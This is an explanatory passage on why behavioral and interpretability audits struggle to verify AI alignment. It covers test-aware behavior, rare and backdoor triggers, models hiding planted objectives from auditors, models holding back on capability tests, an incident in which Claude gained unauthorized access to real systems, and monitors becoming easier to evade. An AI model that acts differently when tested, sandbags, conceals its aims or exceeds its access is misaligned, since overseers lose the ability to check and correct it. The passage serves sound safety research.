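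A behavioral audit still cannot distinguish between programs that follow the same rule by different mechanisms, or between agents whose different goals call for the same actions in every environment the auditor tries. Trying every history soon becomes impractical, because a deterministic strategy for thirty rounds specifies more than a billion decisions, and a system that reads ordinary text can receive far more inputs. An auditor may also be unable to reproduce some deployment conditions, such as real customers or next year's news.

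### When behavior depends on signs of a test

An agent may also behave differently because someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identifiability problem. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure that can produce only a finite set of histories. An alignment hypothesis θ describes how the agent would behave after every history h. It does this with a policy π(a|h, z), where z is any other information available to the agent that correlates with testing. The agent doesn't have to recognize the test, because z could be something as simple as an unusually tidy prompt.

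The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives the same distribution of test results as the true one. Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many histories, that policies can respond to z, and that two hypotheses agree in every test situation but differ elsewhere. None of these tests can then distinguish the two hypotheses, so compliance in them doesn't establish that the agent is aligned. In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the evaluator's and the agent's choice probabilities, averaged over z. Each action in the tests has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the averages are equal.

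The proof is short because the third assumption supplies the pair of hypotheses. The conclusion also holds for policies that don't respond to z. For example, neither Tit for Tat nor Grim Trigger responds to signs of a test, but the two are indistinguishable against a partner who always cooperates. Dependence on z matters because an auditor may replay a conversation from deployment word for word and still get different behavior if some other cue is missing.

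How often such a pair exists depends on the class of policies. Suppose the auditor knows that an agent is deterministic and has at most N internal states. If two such agents ever behave differently, some sequence of partner moves will show the difference within 2N − 1 rounds. With two states, the auditor needs four sequences of two moves to identify the full strategy. With ten states, the auditor needs 262,144 sequences, and with 20, about 275 billion. Once the auditor has run all the sequences, the theorem's third assumption is false for this class. If any policy is possible, the assumption is true for every finite test.

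Santos-Grueiro argues that large language models are flexible enough to satisfy the assumption, but describes the theorem as a conditional impossibility result, not a universal one. A constraint on behavior outside the tests could remove the ambiguity. What an audit can establish therefore depends heavily on which policies training tends to produce, which the theorem does not address.

In a toy example from the paper, an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever guardrails are scarce. All three pass the tests. Removing some guardrails would separate the first agent from the others. To separate the last two, an auditor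 could remove the guardrails from a layout where the dangerous route saves no steps.

Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much behavior can change. Let R say whether a situation comes from testing or deployment, with equal odds, and let Z be everything the agent observes. Then the frequency of any action can differ between testing and deployment by at most

√(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about R. If this is 0.01, an action that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 14 percent of deployment cases.

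If nobody could guess with more than 51 percent accuracy whether an input came from a test, no action's frequency could differ by more than two percentage points between test and non-test inputs. An auditor can train a classifier to make this guess, but the agent might respond to cues that the classifier misses.

### Triggers that tests rarely include

Behavior can also get worse in deployment simply because the inputs differ from those in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

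In Srivastava's model, "trigger" inputs have a probability of at most ε in tests and at least δ in deployment. A safe system and an unsafe one behave identically except on triggers, where their expected losses differ by L on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor runs m randomly drawn tests and estimates the average loss in deployment. Whatever method the auditor uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

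(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the probability that no test contains a trigger. If mε is at most 1/6, this probability is at least 5/6, so the error is at least (5/24)δL.

Suppose that δ = 0.01, L = 1 and the safe system never fails. The unsafe system then has a risk of 0.01, and the auditor's error is at least 0.0021, about a fifth of that risk. The actual error is larger than this bound, because an auditor whose tests contain no triggers can't do better than guess 0.005, halfway between the two possible risks, and be wrong by 0.005 either way.

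Suppose triggers make up one in 60,000 test inputs and the auditor runs 10,000 tests. About 85 percent of such audits would include no triggers.

The usual calculation after a clean audit looks much more reassuring. If n random tests produce no failures, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03 percent after 10,000 tests. The bound holds because a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. By Srivastava's figures, for example, 2,996 tests give a 95 percent chance of encountering a trigger with a frequency of 0.001.

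This is compatible with a deployment failure rate of 1 percent, because the 3/n bound holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. If the auditor assumes that no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the tests, the bound for deployment is 3k/n. In the example, triggers are 600 times as common in deployment, so the bound is 18 percent, which is correct but not very useful. Both bounds also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bounds double.

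An auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow instead of sampling at random. Srivastava proves a separate bound for auditors who choose each test after seeing the earlier results. The trigger inputs are scattered unpredictably, so every new test has the same probability ε of hitting one. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). The bound contains ε instead of δ because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. With the same numbers as before, the bound is only about 0.0000035.

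Srivastava uses cryptography to get a trigger that is common in deployment but impossible to find. Someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key for constructing inputs that set off the behavior, and the auditor has no practical way to construct them. This describes a deliberately planted backdoor much better than a natural trigger such as snow.

### Searching among equally successful policies

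An auditor who can ask about any situation may still need too many questions. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies policies that earn nearly the same reward, so an auditor can learn little from an agent's score about which one it follows. In the paper's main example, the agent enters one of M branches at random, and every action earns the same reward. Each candidate policy takes an unusual action on one branch and the ordinary action on all the others.

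The auditor can choose any situation and learn the exact probability of each action there. But a question about the wrong branch rules out only one candidate policy. With M branches, the chance of identifying the right policy after n questions is at most (n + 1)/M. For 1,000 branches, a 90 percent chance requires at least 899 questions. If each branch is a combination of 20 yes-or-no features of a prompt, there are about a million branches, and the same 90 percent chance requires more than 940,000 questions.

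An audit is difficult when each question reveals little. Suppose an agent has 20 separate habits, each of which it may or may not have, and each habit can be checked with a single prompt. There are about a million possible policies, but 20 questions are enough to identify the right one. Shihab and colleagues emphasize this condition, and their experiments include cases that were easy to audit despite having very many possible policies. They also prove that penalizing departures from a reference policy that auditors have already checked can shrink the set of candidates.

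Auditors usually see sampled actions instead of exact probabilities, which makes the search much slower. Suppose an agent misbehaves 1 percent of the time in 999 situations and 2 percent of the time in one unknown situation. The paper's argument implies that an auditor needs at least 285,000 samples to detect the higher rate with false-alarm and miss rates that total at most one third.

If agents take all branches equally often in deployment, the hidden branch is also rare in use. The long search matters most when the unusual action is catastrophic or when users reach that branch more often than others.

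### Answers that the auditor can't check

All these results assume that the auditor can recognize a failure. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that knows more than the person who grades it. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer the system considers most probable.

In one example, developers train a system to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's judgments as feedback. The engineer is right about all the training examples but would miss some subtle bugs. An honest agent that reports its own opinion of the code can get a perfect score in training, and so can an "evaluation simulator" that predicts what the engineer would say.

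The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that training doesn't favor one fully capable agent over another. Under these assumptions, training may produce the simulator, so feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator.

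The theorem is about training, but an audit graded by the same engineer could go wrong in a similar way. If the code had a subtle bug that the engineer missed, the engineer would fail the honest agent for calling the code incorrect and pass the simulator for calling it correct. Auditors can avoid this by inserting bugs themselves, so that they know the right answer in advance, but this tests honesty only about the kinds of bugs they know how to write.

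Like the indistinguishability theorem, this theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible. Real training procedures favor some solutions over others, and they might favor honest agents or simulators, but the theorem gives no probability for either.

### Refuting claims and estimating risks

Behavioral audits are best at refuting claims. One reproducible failure shows that a system doesn't always behave safely, whatever its policy is in other situations. An auditor can also run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. A difference in behavior refutes the claim that those signs don't affect the system, but no difference leaves other signs untested.

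Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much harder it is to establish that something didn't happen than that it did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is evidence that the search can detect similar ones, but it doesn't rule out incidents that look different.

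These incidents also complicate the distinction between behavior in tests and behavior in real use. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so its actions had real consequences. Those actions alone don't show whether Claude believed the instructions or would have done the same thing without them.

Limits on an agent's abilities can make an audit that finds no misbehavior more informative. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it thinks that nobody is testing it, but mistakes 1 percent of tests for real use. Only about 1 in 23,000 audits of 1,000 tests each would find no misbehavior. The auditor would need evidence that the agent makes mistakes that often, and a more capable successor might make fewer.

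Worst-case theorems also don't establish how likely the worst case is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system has the trigger that appears in one in 60,000 test inputs. A clean audit of 10,000 tests lowers this probability only to 8.6 percent, because most audits of that size would miss the trigger even if it were there. A clean audit with a 95 percent chance of exposing the trigger would lower the probability to about 0.6 percent. Researchers can estimate an audit's chance of success by planting hidden behaviors in models, as in the auditing games and the AuditBench benchmark discussed in the next section. The starting probability has to come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar training.

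### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence. It separates pervasive misalignment, meaning unintended aims that affect behavior across most situations, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The report claims that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. The difference makes sense because ordinary tests are much more likely to reveal a problem that appears everywhere than one with a rare trigger.

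To support its claim about pervasive misalignment, Anthropic cites an assessment of the models, experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of the training that produced the current models. All of these except the assessment are evidence about which policies training tends to produce, a question the indistinguishability theorem leaves open. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

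METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

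These conclusions are consistent, because a system that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of one, whatever its strategy would be if it could. But this argument has to be made again for each more capable model. It also assumes that the models didn't deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, since a failure could mean either that a model couldn't do the task or that it held back.

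The review assessed Anthropic's argument and was not a new audit of the models. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

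### What each claim requires

The assumptions in this table are in addition to the audit's evidence. In the third row, the input includes any signs of a test.

| Claim | Evidence from the audit | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The system sometimes does X | One reproducible instance | The grader identified X correctly |
| The failure rate in tested conditions is below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence | n clean tests | The tests are independent random samples, and the grader catches every failure |
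| The failure rate in deployment is below 3k/n, with 95 percent confidence | n clean tests | The same, and no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment |
| The system follows a particular strategy | Records that rule out every other candidate | The true strategy is one of the candidates |
| The system has no hidden trigger | A search that finds none | The search would find any trigger that the system could plausibly have |
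| The system can't do X | Failures despite serious attempts to get it to do X | The system isn't holding back |
| The system answers honestly | Correct answers to questions that the auditor can check | It behaves the same way on questions that the auditor can't check |
| The system has the goals its developers intended | Choices in several different environments | The auditor knows how the system turns goals into actions, and the environments rule out other goals |
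| The risk of catastrophe is low | Tests of behavior, abilities and safeguards | The tests would reveal dangerous abilities, or the safeguards would work against policies that training could plausibly produce |

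## Does access to a model's internals remove the ambiguity?

The two Tit for Tat programs described earlier make the same moves in every game. But an auditor who inspects their memory after five rounds can tell them apart, because one stores only the opponent's last move and the other stores a transcript of all five rounds.

A neural network's internals include its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it calculates between input and output. An auditor who can see the activations h observes p(x, h) instead of only p(x), and two models with the same p(x) can differ in p(x, h). The weights also let the auditor change an activation partway through a calculation and see the effect on the output. When several strategies fit the test results, the training data provide separate evidence about which one the model was likely to learn.

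Strictly speaking, an auditor with the weights has the full strategy, because the weights determine the probability of every output after every input. But nobody can understand a strategy by reading billions of numbers. The auditor needs a shorter description, such as "this part of the network stores the partner's last move", and several descriptions may fit the same network. The auditor therefore has a new identifiability problem, which is to infer the correct description from the network's activations.

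### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers to imitate human judgment. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for hiding the reason.

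A model with 47 separate habits would behave the same way in those 47 situations as a model that does whatever it expects reward models to like. To distinguish the two, Marks and colleagues looked at five flaws they had not rewarded the model for exploiting. The model exploited those too, along with new flaws described in a prompt. This is strong evidence that it had learned the general objective.

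Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to trace its odd behavior to the reward-model flaws and name more than 90 percent of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the flaws. Two teams used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

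| Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | A feature pointed to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Prefilling revealed odd behaviors, and a feature then pointed to the documents | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers mentioned reward models, and a keyword search found the documents | 10 |
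| Queries only | None | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the answer in the training data, which contained only about 450 sequences of invented documents among 4.5 million. The fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and examined which autoencoder features it activated. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th, so the autoencoder was convenient but unnecessary for this step. The autoencoder did better than the search when the auditor started from an example of the behavior, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. The search usually failed on these examples, but they still activated features about reward-model flaws.

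The team with only query access identified less than 15 percent of the behaviors and never found their cause. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each odd behavior. Access to the training data would have ruled out many of these explanations, because the data contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviors.

Yet the model's answers could have revealed the objective, because the model could list all 52 flaws when asked directly about the invented Oxford study that first described them. The unsuccessful team didn't know to ask, so the failure was one of search rather than identifiability. The team that couldn't use autoencoders found the objective from queries and training data, without examining the model's internals. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes data access as crucial but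 advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The teams also differed in size and experience, and only the unsuccessful one consisted entirely of people from outside Anthropic.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, each in two ways, by training on documents that described the behavior or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

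The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were "scaffolded" black-box tools, which use another model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers.

| Scaffolded tool | What it makes the audited model do | Success rate |
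|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a text that has no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |

Without the scaffolding, the same three techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it, so much of the improvement probably came from trying more prompts.

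Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained, with the weaker of two methods, not to confess. For these models, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sometimes the tools found useful evidence that the investigator couldn't interpret. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating.

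In the auditing game, every team with the weights also had the training data, while AuditBench included tools for reading activations but none for searching the training data. Together, the two experiments suggest that training data and varied prompts currently help auditors more than interpretability tools do. They don't show that activations contain little information about hidden behaviors, because a better investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best current models, might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

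An auditor can use these success rates in the earlier calculation about clean audits. If the starting probability of a hidden behavior is 10 percent and there are no false alarms, finding nothing with a method that succeeds 58 percent of the time lowers that probability to 4.5 percent. At 22.2 percent, the average success rate for the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8 percent.

### Planted and natural objectives

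These calculations assume that natural hidden behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes with the original models. The activations differed in ways that revealed the purpose of the finetuning, even on unrelated text. According to the paper, these traces are artificially stronger than those ordinary training would leave, because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and aims.

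In the auditing game, the invented documents stated the key facts explicitly. If a model instead learns an objective gradually from millions of ordinary examples, there may be no such documents, and a keyword search would then find nothing decisive. The model might also be less able to describe an objective it had never read about.

Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in both experiments were trained to resist questioning, and a model with a natural objective may not have had such training. Neither experiment therefore gives a reliable detection rate for natural objectives.

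### Many explanations of one network

An auditor who finds something suspicious inside a model still has to explain what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

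One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". To test the first version, a researcher finds the activations that seem to represent "both inputs are 1" and copies them from a run with inputs 1 and 1 into a run with inputs 1 and 0. If the network uses this algorithm, its output should change from 1 to 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms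 this way. Both passed every test, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

The number of circuits is not surprising, since a circuit passes if it gives the right outputs, which is a test of behavior. The network may also contain several parts that can each compute XOR, in which case more than one circuit is really there. The result for algorithms is more troubling because copying activations tests the mechanism directly and still didn't single out one algorithm.

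Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These networks are tiny compared with language models, so the counts may not carry over. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to recognize handwritten digits, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

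One response to the ambiguity is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Such an explanation is often good enough. An auditor who wants to stop a model from putting chocolate in recipes can use any explanation that leads to an effective change.

But the reply works only if the remaining explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. They must for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, but they may not for a language model. For example, a unit that becomes active when the partner first defects could represent "the partner just defected" or "the partner has defected at some point". Both explanations fit until the partner cooperates again, when the unit should switch off under the first explanation and stay on under the second. Tit for Tat needs the first kind of memory and Grim Trigger needs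 the second, so an auditor who chose the wrong explanation could also predict the wrong moves.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as checking that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out don't affect the behavior.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. An autoencoder approximates a vector of activations h by

ĥ = Wz + b,

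where each column of W is the direction of one feature, z contains the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and b is a constant. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping the number of active features small. Different sets of directions can do this about equally well.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair of autoencoders one to one and counted a matched feature as shared if its directions in the two autoencoders were similar enough. Two autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

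Many of the unshared features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well when the feature would be active. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a basic unit of the model's own computation. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to training getting stuck in any of many separate solutions, so the differences don't prove that there is more than one best solution. An older type of autoencoder was also more consistent between seeds.

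Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

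Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often find the same region but divide it along different axes. This resembles the earlier example in which an analyst could not distinguish caution and forgiveness from a rotated pair of factors. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a finding about the whole region than in the label of one unstable feature, although even agreement between runs is not proof.

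### Beliefs, stated reasoning and actions

Researchers who know what they are looking for can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a known quantity from the activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to study what language models "believe" during games, meaning what a probe can predict about hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy or cards. They also asked the models about the same facts in words.

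The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from training, since Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes, but not the models, on correct answers. To check whether the probes were solving the problem themselves, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw record of the game. This predictor was almost as accurate as the probe for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past moves. For two quantities that require more calculation, its accuracy was close to chance, so the models must have done some of that calculation.

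The models often failed to act on this information. Choosing the best action for the beliefs the probes found would have improved payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Pushing the activations toward a particular belief had only a weak effect on the models' actions. An analyst who assumed that these models choose optimally and inferred their beliefs from their moves would therefore often be wrong.

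Models that reason in writing before they act provide another kind of evidence. Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied one such model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents, including Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured how likely the model was to name each opponent and to choose each move. Its belief about the opponent generally settled before its choice of move, and a correct belief usually made the best move more likely.

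The link between belief and action seems stronger here than in Sobotka and colleagues' work, possibly because their models had to choose an action in the repeated games without writing any reasoning first. But the two papers used different models and measures, so comparing them doesn't show that written reasoning made the difference.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the written reasoning was incomplete. In one round against Tit for Tat, a method for reading activations as words found "exploit" 605 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) before the model wrote it. The moves were also an unreliable guide to the model's beliefs. Against an opponent who chose at random, the model named the right type only 26 percent of the time but gave the best move, defecting, an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is also the best response to Always Cooperate and Always Defect.

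The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose a model cooperates and writes that it trusts its partner, but a probe of its activations indicates that the partner probably uses Always Defect. The model may be hiding what it expects, or its activations may contain information that it doesn't use. A researcher could shift the activations toward "Always Cooperate" and see whether the model's moves or written reasons change. If neither changes, the probe has probably found information that has little effect on the decision, although the shift may have missed the activations that matter.
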